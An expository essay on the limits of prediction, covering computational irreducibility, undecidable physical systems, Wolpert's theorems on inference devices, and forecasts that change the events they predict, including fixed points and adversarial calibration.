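To find out whether a given cell in Rule 90 will be black after a million steps, we only need to compare two numbers of about 20 binary digits each. Wolfram knows of no similar shortcut for Rule 30, which produces a pattern that looks random. In 2019 he offered a prize for proving or disproving that finding the colour of the middle cell after *n* steps always takes at least about *n* steps of work. He believes that nearly all processes in nature that are not obviously simple are irreducible.

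A related system, Rule 110, can run any program if the starting row is set up correctly. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is as hard as any problem that computers can solve efficiently. If many processors working at once could jump far ahead in Rule 110, they could also speed up all of those problems, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

| Claim | Status |
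|---|---|
| No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. | Proved |
| A method that predicts every program's answer within a time limit must sometimes take longer than the limit. | Proved |
| Using many processors at once does not allow large jumps ahead in Rule 110. | Proved, if some efficiently solvable problems cannot be sped up in this way |
| Rule 30 has no shortcut. | Conjecture |
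| Nearly all natural processes that are not obviously simple have no shortcut. | Conjecture |

If Wolfram's conjecture is right, nobody can predict an irreducible system by finding a shortcut, but people who know its starting state could still predict it by running an exact copy on faster hardware. The conjecture also applies only to detailed predictions. If Rule 30 produces equal numbers of black and white cells in the long run, as it appears to, a forecast that about half the cells will be black is correct and requires no calculation.

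### Particles, materials and fluids that compute

The halting theorem applies to any physical system that can run every program. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), Cristopher Moore showed that a system as simple as one particle moving through a three-dimensional force field can do this. Even someone who knew the particle's exact starting position and velocity could have no general method for answering most questions about its long-run motion.

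Moore stores a computer's memory in the position of a point. Suppose the memory is an endless row of 0s and 1s, and the computer reads one of them at a time. The digits to the right of the reading position form the binary expansion of the point's first coordinate, and the digits to the left form that of the second. When the computer moves one place to the right, the first coordinate doubles and drops its first digit, and the second halves to make room for that digit. A point that jumps around a square by simple stretching and squeezing rules can therefore carry out a computation. The program stops if the point reaches a certain region, so whether the point will ever reach that region is undecidable.

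The construction needs unlimited precision. If the square is a metre wide, the hundredth binary digit changes the point's position by less than a million-billionth of the width of a proton. Beyond about 116 digits, far fewer than a pocket calculator stores, the changes are smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary notions of distance to fail.

Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas showed in 2012 that adding a little random noise to systems of this general kind makes their long-run statistics computable. Nobody can then predict where the point will be, but a computer can work out how often it will visit each region.

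Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar result about materials in *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015). The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest, and it affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. They described a family of materials in which atoms on a flat grid interact only with their neighbours. For each program, the family includes a material that has a gap or lacks one depending on whether the program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can determine from a description of the material whether it has a gap for every material in the family.

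This result concerns an infinite grid. A computer can calculate the energies of a finite piece of material directly, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of atoms. A ten-by-ten grid of atoms with only two states each already has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Calculations on small pieces also do not show how larger ones will behave, because the gap may seem to exist until the grid reaches some enormous size and then vanish.

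Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas (2021) constructed a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, that can run any program. The program stops when a particle carried by the fluid reaches a certain region. No general method can therefore predict whether a particle released at a given point will ever get there. The flow exists in a specially designed curved space, not in an ordinary tank of water.

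The lack of viscosity seemed an important limitation, because friction smooths out fine details. In *Turing complete Navier–Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Søren Dyhr, Ángel González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas constructed steady flows with viscosity that can also run any program. These flows also exist only in certain curved spaces, and a particle's exact position still has to store the program's memory.

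| System | Undecidable question | What has to be unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's particle | Will it ever reach a given region? | Time and precision |
| The materials on a grid | Is there a spectral gap? | The size of the material |
| The computing fluids | Will a particle in the fluid ever reach a given region? | Time and precision |

Undecidable questions about a system's future can become decidable when time or the system's size is limited. Whether Moore's particle will reach the region within the next hour is decidable, because a computer can calculate an hour of its motion to the required precision. If a system has a finite number of configurations, running a copy for long enough also settles its long-run future, as it does for a finite computer.

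Predicting the long-run future of a finite system can still take an impossibly long time. A system of only 400 bits has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ configurations, more than the number of operations that Lloyd estimates the whole universe has performed. If such a system passes through most of its configurations and there is no shortcut for predicting it, a computer could in principle work out its long-run future, but no computer in our universe will ever finish. This follows from the size of the numbers and the assumption that there is no shortcut, not from the halting theorem.

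### Whether undecidability rules out a simulated universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino drew the much larger conclusion that our universe cannot be a simulation. They suppose that the deepest theory of physics, from which space and time emerge, would be a formal system with axioms and mechanical rules. Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results then imply that some true statements about the universe do not follow from the axioms by any algorithm. Faizal and his colleagues propose that these truths can be reached only through what they call non-algorithmic understanding, which a simulation would lack because every simulation is an algorithm.

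Gödel's theorem does not by itself rule out a computer that simulates the universe, because the theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and a computer can produce a state without proving anything about it. For example, no general method can tell whether a starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life will eventually die out, but any laptop can run the game step by step for as long as its memory lasts. Like the universe, a simulator only has to produce each state from the one before it, without answering every question about where the states will lead.

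Their argument would work if the universe had to settle an undecidable question to reach its next state. But the undecidability in the examples above comes from asking about infinite time or infinite size. Wolpert made this point before their paper appeared. He wrote that some properties of physical systems may be uncomputable, but that nobody could measure them, so they do not conflict with the physical Church–Turing thesis. An experiment would conflict with the thesis if no computer could reproduce its result, even with complete data and unlimited time. Wolpert writes that nobody has ever proposed such an experiment.

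Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human beings are not subject to the halting theorem, which Lloyd mentions as one of the more extreme arguments that computers cannot think. The argument requires people to be able to recognise truths that no algorithm could reach. There is little evidence that they can, since people make mistakes and often cannot tell whether a complicated program will stop.

Even if our universe contained something that no ordinary computer could calculate, this would not exclude a simulation run from outside. Wolpert notes that his analysis does not cover universes whose computers are more powerful than Turing machines. The laws of an outside universe could allow such computers, and nobody could rule this out by studying the physics of ours.

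## Wolpert's theorems about inference devices

The halting theorem limits only predictors that are ordinary computers, so it does not rule out a Laplace's demon that uses a more powerful machine. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits that apply to those machines too. His theorems hold even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and they would hold even if signals could travel faster than light. They are this general because they describe a predictor only by its setup and its answer. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gave simpler versions of the theorems and extended them to knowledge.

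### A predictor as two functions

Suppose a forecaster asks her computer at 9 a.m. whether the sky over Greenwich will be cloudy at noon, and at 11 a.m. it answers yes or no. The program, the data, the question and the answer are all facts about the history of the universe, so Wolpert starts with the set *U* of possible histories. Each history *u* in *U* covers all places and times and obeys the laws of physics.

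An inference device is a pair of functions (*X*, *Y*) on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The only requirement is that the device answers yes in at least one history and no in at least one other.

The definition does not involve time, so a device may give its answer after the event. Someone who looks at the sky at noon and reports the weather at one o'clock is an inference device, and so is someone who looks up last year's weather in a diary. If a person programs a machine or interprets its output, Wolpert counts the person and the machine together as one device.

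*U* can leave out some of the histories that the laws allow. In Wolpert's examples, it contains only histories in which the agent is alive and of sound mind and answers the question. His test of a device, described next, allows no exceptions, so no real forecaster could pass if *U* included histories in which a power cut stopped it from answering.

### Weak inference

Let Γ (the Greek capital gamma) be any quantity with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. A device weakly infers Γ if, for each value *γ* that Γ can have, there is a setup *x* with this property:

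in every history *u* with *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = *γ*, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 otherwise

For each question of the form "Does Γ have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories, and Γ is either 1 or 2, which could stand for a clear or a cloudy sky.

| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | 1 (clear) |
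| *b* | 2 | no | 1 (clear) |
| *c* | 1 | no | 2 (cloudy) |

Setup 1 works for the question "Is the sky clear?" because it occurs in histories *a* and *c*, and the device correctly answers yes in *a* and no in *c*. Setup 2 works for the question "Is the sky cloudy?" because it occurs only in history *b*, where the sky is clear and the device correctly answers no. The device therefore weakly infers the state of the sky.

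This test is very easy to pass. The device answers "Is the sky cloudy?" correctly only because setup 2 never occurs under a cloudy sky. The definition requires that a suitable setup exist, but not that anyone could choose it on a given day. Suppose a device has to predict whether rain will fall on it tomorrow. We could put it in the Atacama Desert for the question "Will it rain on you?" and in a rainforest in the wet season for "Will you stay dry?" If we can rely on the weather in both places, the device is right to answer no both times, so it counts as inferring whether rain will fall on it. Wolpert accepts that a device can meet the definition even by being right by accident.

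The same trick proves a positive result, that for any quantity, some device infers it. We pick two histories in which the quantity has different values, give each a setup that occurs in no other history, and let the device answer no in both. For any value we ask about, the quantity lacks that value in at least one of the two histories, and the setup for that history guarantees that "no" is correct. (The device also has to answer yes somewhere, so there must be a third history.) This result tells us little about whether anyone could build a useful forecasting machine. But the easy test makes the impossibility theorems stronger, because a device that fails it would also fail any stricter version.

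### No device can infer its own answer

Every device fails the test for at least one quantity, its own answer *Y*. To infer *Y*, it would need a setup for each of two questions, "Is your answer yes?" and "Is your answer no?" Any setup works for "Is your answer yes?" But "Is your answer no?" is the question that defeated Ismael's oracle, and the correct reply is always the opposite of the one the device gives. A suitable setup *x* would have to guarantee that

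*Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*)

in every history *u* with *X*(*u*) = *x*. Since *Y* is always 1 or −1, and neither equals its own negative, there is no such setup. Wolpert calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem.

In this proof, −*Y* serves as the flipped diagonal. Sealing the answer in an envelope works against a counterpredictive device, but it does not help here because the question is about the sealed answer itself. The theorem does not conflict with Wolpert's later result about self-simulating computers, because such a computer works out an earlier state of its own memory, not the opposite of its final answer.

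Wolpert also gives the question a physical form. Let *V* be the set of all possible states of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the device is answering yes, and let *V*′ be the set of states at noon that the laws produce from those in *V*. At nine o'clock, we ask the device, "Will the universe be outside *V*′ at noon?"

If the device answers yes, the universe is in *V* at eleven and so in *V*′ at noon, and the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe is outside *V* at eleven. If the laws also fix the past from the present, as Laplace supposed, no state outside *V* can lead into *V*′, so the universe is outside *V*′ at noon and the answer is wrong again. Without that condition, two states at eleven might lead to the same state at noon, and "no" could be correct.

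In this form, the question is about where the particles of the universe will be at noon, and Laplace's intelligence should be able to answer any question of that kind. But nobody would ask this one without the device in mind, because the states in *V*′ may have nothing in common except that they come from states in which the device answers yes.

### Why more power does not help

The proof does not depend on how the device arrives at its answer. A faster device, or one that could solve the halting problem, would still end with a yes or a no. The device would be wrong even if it answered the question about *V*′ the day after, with complete records of the state at noon.

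Even someone who knew the whole future could not help the device by handing it the correct answer on a note. The correct answer is always the opposite of the one the device gives, so if the device is going to answer no, a correct note would read "yes". The note can be correct only if the device does not follow it, because copying the note would make it false.

Wolpert also shows that Laplace could not solve this problem by building a second demon for the question the first gets wrong, more demons for the questions the second gets wrong, and an overseer to choose among them. The overseer and all the demons together count as one device with one final answer, so they get some question about that answer wrong.

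Others may still be able to learn the fact itself. If a committee votes on the question "Will this committee vote no?", its decision will be wrong either way, but anyone who hears the result will know the correct answer.

### Two devices that infer each other

Another device may be able to answer a question that the first cannot, but the second Laplace's demon theorem limits how far two devices can each answer the questions the other cannot.

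It requires the two devices to be setup distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose that Bob is a device with setup function *X*₁ and answer *Y*₁, and Alice is a device with *X*₂ and *Y*₂. If each could weakly infer the other's answer:

- Bob would have a setup *x*₁ for the question "Is Alice's answer yes?", which guarantees that *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
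- Alice would have a setup *x*₂ for the question "Is Bob's answer no?", which guarantees that *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.

Because the devices are setup distinguishable, there is a history in which Bob is in setup *x*₁ and Alice is in setup *x*₂. In that history, their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. So at least one of them cannot infer the other.

The table shows what happens when Bob and Alice face these two questions at the same time.

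| Bob: "Is Alice's answer yes?" | Alice: "Is Bob's answer no?" | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Bob |
| yes | no | Alice |
| no | yes | Alice |
| no | no | Bob |

Exactly one of Alice and Bob is right in each case. If Alice answers at ten and Bob overhears her before he answers at eleven, Bob can always be right, which makes Alice always wrong. The theorem allows this, because it rules out only that both are guaranteed to be right.

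Neither question is about the device that has to answer it, and someone else may be able to predict each answer perfectly. The theorem therefore covers many more quantities than the device's own answer. If two devices are setup distinguishable and the second can infer the first, then the first cannot infer the second's answer.

### Particles on a grid

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid of particle pairs. Each pair has a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle's spin is up or down. A history is a position on the grid. The purple device's setup is the position's row, and its answer is the spin of the purple particle there. The yellow device's setup is the position's column, and its answer is the spin of the yellow particle there.

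| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | up, up | down, down | up, up |
| Row 2 | up, down | down, up | up, down |
| Row 3 | down, down | up, down | up, up |

The purple device infers the yellow one. In row 1, the two spins always match, so the purple spin correctly answers the question "Is the yellow spin up?" In row 2, they always differ, so the purple spin correctly answers "Is the yellow spin down?"

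For the yellow device to infer the purple one, one column would have to contain only matching pairs and another only differing pairs. But every pair in row 1 matches, so no column can contain only differing pairs. No arrangement of spins avoids this conflict, however large the grid is.

Nothing on the grid calculates or decides anything, so the example also shows how little a system needs to count as an inference device.

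### What the second theorem depends on

Mutual inference is possible if the devices are not setup distinguishable. Suppose that one switch sets the question for both Bob and Alice. In one position, each has to say whether the other's answer is yes, and their answers match in every possible history. In the other position, each has to say whether the other's answer is no, and their answers always differ. Both are then always right. One of them would have to be wrong if they were asked different questions, but the shared switch prevents that.

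Wolpert also shows that three devices can infer each other in a circle even if every two of them are setup distinguishable. Suppose Bob judges Alice's answer, Alice judges Carol's, and Carol judges Bob's. Each has a switch that selects the question "Is the answer yes?" or "Is the answer no?" A device is right if its own answer matches the one it judges when the question is "Is the answer yes?" and differs from it when the question is "Is the answer no?" Going once around the circle returns to the first answer, so all three can be right only if the number of differences is even. If the universe allows only settings with an even number of "no" questions, all three can always be right, and any two switches can still be in any combination of positions. If all three switches can be in any combination, at least one device must sometimes fail.

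Wolpert suggests that we could think of a device as having free will, in a limited sense, if the setups of the other devices do not restrict its own. Two devices with free will in this sense cannot both predict each other with guaranteed accuracy. The condition concerns only which combinations of setups are possible, so even two coin-operated machines in different cities meet it, though we would not ordinarily say that they have free will.

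### Strong inference

Weak inference concerns the answer that another device actually gives. Wolpert also wanted to describe a device that could work out what another device would answer in any of its setups, as one computer can emulate another. Bob strongly infers Alice if, for each of her setups and each question about her answer, he has a setup that does two things:

- It forces Alice into that setup.
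- It guarantees that Bob answers the question correctly.

For example, Alice might be a computer, and Bob an engineer who loads her program and data and knows what she will print. A device that strongly infers another can infer everything the other infers. Strong inference is also transitive, so if Bob strongly infers Alice and Alice strongly infers Carol, then Bob strongly infers Carol. Weak inference is not generally transitive.

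No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are setup distinguishable. If Bob strongly infers Alice, she cannot infer him even weakly. If she could, some setup of hers would guarantee that her answer differs from his. But Bob can force her into that setup while guaranteeing that their answers match, which is a contradiction.

Wolpert defines a universal device as one that strongly infers every other device on a given list and weakly infers every quantity on it. The list must leave out the universal device's own answer, which the device cannot infer. There can be at most one universal device, a limit Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem", and there may be none. The limit would also apply over time, because the same machine at another moment counts as a different device. A machine could therefore be universal at only one moment.

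Ordinary computers are different, since any two general-purpose computers with enough memory can emulate each other. A computer emulates another by running a copy of its program, without affecting the original, whereas strong inference requires control over the original device. Two engineers cannot both have full control over each other's question, but they could each study a copy of the other's machine.

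### Questions a device cannot even ask

So far, the device has not needed to represent the question it is answering. Wolpert also defines self-aware devices, which have a question function as well as a setup and an answer. He assumes that each possible question can occur with either answer.

Suppose that Bob can ask *n* different questions and Alice can ask *m*, both finite numbers. Alice can be in 2*m* different conditions, because she can answer yes or no to each of her questions. For Bob to ask about each condition ("Is Alice asking this and answering yes?"), *n* must be at least 2*m*. For Alice to ask about each of Bob's conditions, *m* must be at least 2*n*. Both cannot be true, because *n* would then be at least 4*n*. At least one of them therefore cannot ask about some of the other's conditions, whether or not the answers would be correct.

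The same argument applies to a single device, which would need at least 2*n* questions to ask about all of its own conditions. This resembles Popper's physical obstacle, in which a machine's memory is too small to hold a complete description of itself.

For any device that checks whether self-aware devices answer correctly, Wolpert constructs a self-aware device that the checker always misjudges. This device copies the checker's verdict as its own answer, and its question depends on the verdict so that the right answer is always "no". If the checker says "yes, that is correct", the device has answered "yes", which is wrong, and if the checker says "no, that is not correct", the device has answered "no", which is right. Like the question about *V*′, this device has to be designed for the particular checker that misjudges it.

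### How many questions defeat a device

Wolpert proves that every inference device fails to infer some quantities, but he doesn't count them. We can count them for a small universe of 12 possible histories and a device with three setups, each of which occurs in four histories. A yes/no function assigns yes or no to each history, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, such functions.

To infer one of these functions, the device needs a setup in which its answer matches the function in all four histories, and another in which its answer is the opposite in all four. There are three choices for the matching setup and two for the opposite one. These choices fix the function on eight histories, and it can be anything on the remaining four, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possibilities. The device can therefore infer at most

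3 × 2 × 16 = 96

of the 4,096 functions. This counts six functions twice, so the exact maximum is 90, or about 2%. The share shrinks quickly as the number of histories for each setup grows. A device with 1,000 setups, each occurring in 20 histories, can infer fewer than one in a million yes/no functions.

This result is less restrictive than it sounds, because nearly all of these functions are arbitrary lists that we could produce by tossing a coin for each history. They do not correspond to any question that anyone would put into words. Wolpert writes that the limits are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", because we are usually interested in particular quantities, not all of them.

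The theorems apply to some practical questions, such as what a rival company will bid in a sealed auction or whether an opposing general will attack. Suppose the two sides' setups are independent, each has to answer yes or no, and each side's decision depends on its own answer. Then they cannot both have a method that guarantees a correct answer to every question about the other's decision. If a company's bid instead depends only on its costs, its rival may be able to predict it, and the company may be able to predict the rival too.

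### What other scientists made of the theorems

Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* reported on the work while Wolpert was still refining it. In the article, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the limits on predictors inside the universe "always seemed pretty obvious to me". He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, though he accepted that spelling out the assumptions behind an idea can be useful.

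Wolpert calls the proofs of the two demon theorems "almost trivial" and says that their interest lies in what they imply about the world and our knowledge of it. The short proofs show how few assumptions the theorems need, but they also mean that the conclusions can't contain much more than the definitions. Aaronson's remark fits the first theorem best, since few people would expect a device to answer correctly when the correct answer is the opposite of the one it gives. The second theorem is less obvious, because neither device has to answer a question about itself.

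Scientific American also describes the result as showing that there are quantities that no inference device inside the universe can ascertain. This is stronger than what Wolpert proved. Each device fails to infer some quantity, but the quantity can be different for each device, and his positive result shows that some device infers any quantity we choose. (He does describe a task that defeats every device, but it requires strong inference. The device would have to be able to force the universe into any history we name and also say which history it is in.)

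Wolpert's theorems place no limit on discovering the laws of nature, because a law holds in every history in *U* and his definitions apply only to quantities that differ between histories. A device could store all of these laws and still be unable to say correctly whether its answer will be no. The theorems therefore don't support the physicist Philippe Binder's suggestion, in the same article, that researchers looking for unified laws of physics can at best hope for a "theory of almost everything".

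### Inference and knowledge

The rain example showed that a device can infer a quantity without ever giving the answer yes. This is hardly what we mean by knowing something, and Wolpert's 2017 paper adds a stricter definition, which he calls physical knowledge. Suppose that *W* is the set of histories in which the sky is blue at a certain moment. Roughly, a device knows that the sky is blue in these histories if it meets three conditions:

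- It weakly infers the colour of the sky.
- When the question is "Is the sky blue?", it answers yes in the histories in *W*.
- When the question is about any other colour, it answers no in the histories in *W*.

Each of these questions must also come up in at least one history in *W*. The device that moves between the desert and the rainforest does not meet these conditions if it always answers no.

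Wolpert wanted to avoid two problems in earlier mathematical theories of knowledge. Some of them allow a rock on the Moon to "know" whether it is in sunlight, because sunlight changes its temperature. They also imply that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone who knew the product of two huge primes would also know the primes, even though finding them might take a computer longer than the age of the universe.

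Under Wolpert's definition, a rock knows nothing because it cannot answer questions, and a device need not know all the consequences of what it knows. His example is a thermometer that reliably indicates whether the temperature is ten degrees. Its answer is no at both five degrees and minus five, so it cannot reliably indicate whether the temperature is above freezing. When its answer is yes, we can infer that the temperature is above freezing, but the thermometer does not physically know this. Wolpert accepts that this differs from the ordinary meaning of "know".

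Physical knowledge requires weak inference, so the limits on weak inference also apply to physical knowledge. For every device, there is a quantity whose value it never physically knows. Of any two setup distinguishable devices, at least one never physically knows the other's answer.

### When a device only has to be right most of the time

These theorems all concern devices that are guaranteed to be right. Wolpert also considers devices that, like weather forecasters, are right with some probability. He assigns each history a probability and scores an answer as 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. For each question, he finds the setup with the highest average score, and then averages these highest scores over all the questions. He calls the result the covariance accuracy. It is 1 for a device that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time.

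The second theorem is then much weaker. Wolpert constructs two setup distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracies as close to 1 as we like. Every combination of their setups is still possible, but the combinations that cause trouble are very unlikely.

He obtains a stricter limit by assuming that each device has exactly two setups and that the two devices' setups are statistically independent, so that knowing one setup doesn't help anyone guess the other. Let *α* be the probability of one of Bob's setups and *β* the probability of one of Alice's. Wolpert's bound on the product of their accuracies, *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, is the largest value of an expression over 16 cases. Working through the cases simplifies it to

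*ε*₁*ε*₂ ≤ max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × max(*β*, 1 − *β*)

The product of the accuracies is at most the probability of Bob's more likely setup times the probability of Alice's more likely setup. If each chooses between two setups by tossing a fair coin, the bound is ½ × ½ = ¼.

They can reach this bound if their answers match when both coins land heads and differ otherwise. When Bob's coin lands tails, his answer always differs from Alice's, so he can perfectly answer "Is Alice's answer no?" When his coin lands heads, their answers match half the time, so his answer to "Is Alice's answer yes?" is no better than a guess. His average accuracy is ½, so he is right 75% of the time, and so is Alice.

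For fair coins, Wolpert's proof gives a stronger result, that the two accuracies add up to at most 1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always being right. If Bob is always right about Alice, she can do no better than guess about him. If they are equally accurate, neither can be right more than 75% of the time on average.

The limit is much weaker if the setups are not equally likely. The table compares the cases.

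| Setups of the two devices | Limit on the accuracies |
|---|---|
| Every combination possible, probabilities unrestricted | Both can be as close to 1 as we like, but not both exactly 1 |
| Independent, each setup 50% likely | Product at most 0.25 |
| Independent, one setup of each device 90% likely | Product at most 0.81 |

If each device uses one setup 90% of the time, both can have an accuracy of 0.9, meaning they are right 95% of the time on average. As the likelier setup approaches certainty, the bound approaches 1 and no longer restricts anything. Wolpert says that statistical independence restores strong restrictions on mutual inference, but this is true only if both devices also vary their setups a good deal.

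Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. The resemblance is only formal. Wolpert points out that his framework has no measure of distance or time, so Heisenberg's principle cannot be stated in it.

Strong inference also guarantees less in the probabilistic setting. If Bob strongly infers Alice, and she is always right about the weather, then Bob can infer the weather too. But Wolpert gives an example in which Alice is right almost all the time, Bob strongly infers her, and his accuracy about the weather is still 0. The setups that let Bob emulate Alice occur only in rare histories, and in those histories she does no better than guessing.

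In all of these results, the device still has to answer yes or no. Wolpert mentions a version in which the device would state the probability of an event, as weather forecasters do, but he does not develop it.

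## Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A counterpredictive device falsifies any prediction it receives about its own behavior, but most people react less strongly to forecasts. A forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes publish a number that allows for the reaction and comes true.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that economic forecasters could not allow for the effect of their own forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his 1928 thesis, in which he argued that any forecast published with authority would change what people do and so make itself wrong. The paper also gives two modern examples. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up, so the forecast is self-defeating. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is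 more likely to watch it, so the forecast is self-fulfilling.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and the social scientist Herbert Simon formally answered Morgenstern's argument. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon studied election forecasts. They had to deal with an apparently endless regress, which Grunberg and Modigliani later described in *Reflexive Prediction*. If the forecaster corrects a forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast, and the forecaster has to correct it again.

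### An election forecast that comes true

Suppose a candidate will win 55% of the vote if the published forecast is a tie. Each percentage point above 50% in the forecast costs her 0.2 points, because some of her supporters think she is safe and stay at home. If *p* is the published forecast, her share of the vote is

*R*(*p*) = 0.55 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5)

| Published forecast | Actual share of the vote |
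|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 54% | 54.2% |
| 54.17% | 54.17% |
| 55% | 54% |
| 60% | 53% |

A forecaster who publishes 55% will be wrong by one percentage point. To find a forecast that comes true, she has to solve *p* = *R*(*p*), which gives *p* = 0.65/1.2, or about 54.17%. This value is a fixed point of *R*. If the forecast attracted voters to the likely winner instead of keeping them at home, the minus sign would become a plus, and the fixed point would be 56.25%.

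Simon's argument shows that a fixed point exists for any continuous reaction. It can be drawn in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the actual result up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The reaction curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

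This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. If *R* is a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, there is at least one *p* in the interval with

*R*(*p*) = *p*

To prove it, consider the difference *R*(*p*) − *p*, which is zero or positive at *p* = 0 and zero or negative at *p* = 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must be zero at some *p* from 0 to 1.

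In the election, the endless corrections converge on the fixed point, the forecast that comes true. A forecaster who starts with 55% and keeps replacing her forecast with the result it would produce gets 54%, 54.2%, 54.16% and so on, and each step brings her five times closer to the fixed point. If the reaction were six times as strong, 1.2 instead of 0.2, the same procedure would take her from 55% to 49%, 56.2%, 47.6% and 57.9%, moving further from the fixed point each time. A forecast of about 52.3% would still come true, but she would have to solve the equation to find it.

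She also has to know the curve, although a rough idea of it helps. If she believes the number is 0.2 and it is really 0.3, publishing 54.17% leads to a result of 53.75%, an error of about 0.4 points. If she had ignored the reaction and published 55%, she would have been wrong by 1.5 points.

### More than one forecast can come true

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week. Forecasts of 2% and 95% could both prove correct if published, because the first would worry nobody and the second would cause a panic.

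Each forecast would be correct if published. An editor who knows the reaction curve can't choose between them by asking which is true, because her choice determines whether the bank survives.

### Reactions that jump

The theorem fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose a group of voters wants to prove the forecaster wrong. They all vote for a candidate if the forecast gives her less than 50%, and none of them does otherwise:

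*R*(*p*) = 1 if *p* < 0.5, and *R*(*p*) = 0 if *p* ≥ 0.5

The curve runs along the top of the square, then jumps to the bottom without touching the diagonal, so no published forecast of this group's vote can come true.

A reaction can also jump even when nobody wants to prove the forecaster wrong. Suppose a health ministry will close schools if a forecast of hospital admissions exceeds 10,000. There will be 12,000 admissions if schools stay open and 4,000 if they close. A forecast of 10,000 or fewer leads to 12,000 admissions, and a higher forecast leads to 4,000, so any single-number forecast is wrong. The forecaster can still be right by predicting 12,000 admissions if schools stay open and 4,000 if they close.

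Researchers disagree about how often reactions are continuous. The 2023 paper *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports Henshel's (1995) objection that continuous reactions do not fit what we know about societies, so the theorem rarely applies. His objection is strongest when one official acts on a fixed threshold. But in a large electorate, voters who each switch at a different forecast together produce a nearly smooth curve. The curve still moves in steps of one vote, but this makes the best forecast wrong by only about one vote.

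Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But the earlier *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

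### Forecasting a probability

An election forecaster may want to publish a candidate's chance of winning instead of her share of the vote. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple reaction of this kind, in which a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's voters at home and makes the result closer. If her chance would otherwise be 90%, publishing *p* changes it to

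0.9 − 1.6(*p* − 0.5)²

Publishing 90% lowers her chance to about 64%, and publishing 100% lowers it to 50%. The forecast that comes true is about 78%.

But one election can't show whether a forecast of 78% was right. We can only check probabilities over many forecasts, by testing whether events forecast at 78% happen about 78% of the time. The question is whether a forecaster can stay calibrated in this sense when the forecasts affect the events.

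### An opponent who controls the weather

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain every day, and a rainmaker who controls the weather wants to ruin her record. In 1985, the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting method can be sure of staying calibrated. Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a simple example, in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%.

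On days when the forecaster says 30%, it always rains, and on days when she says 80%, it never does. Every forecast she can give is at least 50 percentage points away from how often it actually rains on the days she gives it. This would be true even if she knew the rainmaker's plan and had unlimited computing power. The rainmaker needs to know only her forecast, which he can calculate in advance if her method is deterministic.

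Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can avoid this by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Each day, the game has three steps:

- The forecaster decides on the odds for her forecast, such as a one in four chance of saying 40% and a three in four chance of saying 50%.
- The rainmaker, who may know these odds and the whole record so far, decides whether it will rain.
- The forecaster draws her forecast and announces it.

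However the rainmaker plays, the forecaster can keep her expected calibration error as small as she likes if the game lasts long enough. The calibration error is the average gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days she used it, weighted by the number of those days. The proof appeared as a technical report in 1991 but was not published in a journal until 1998. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journals rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

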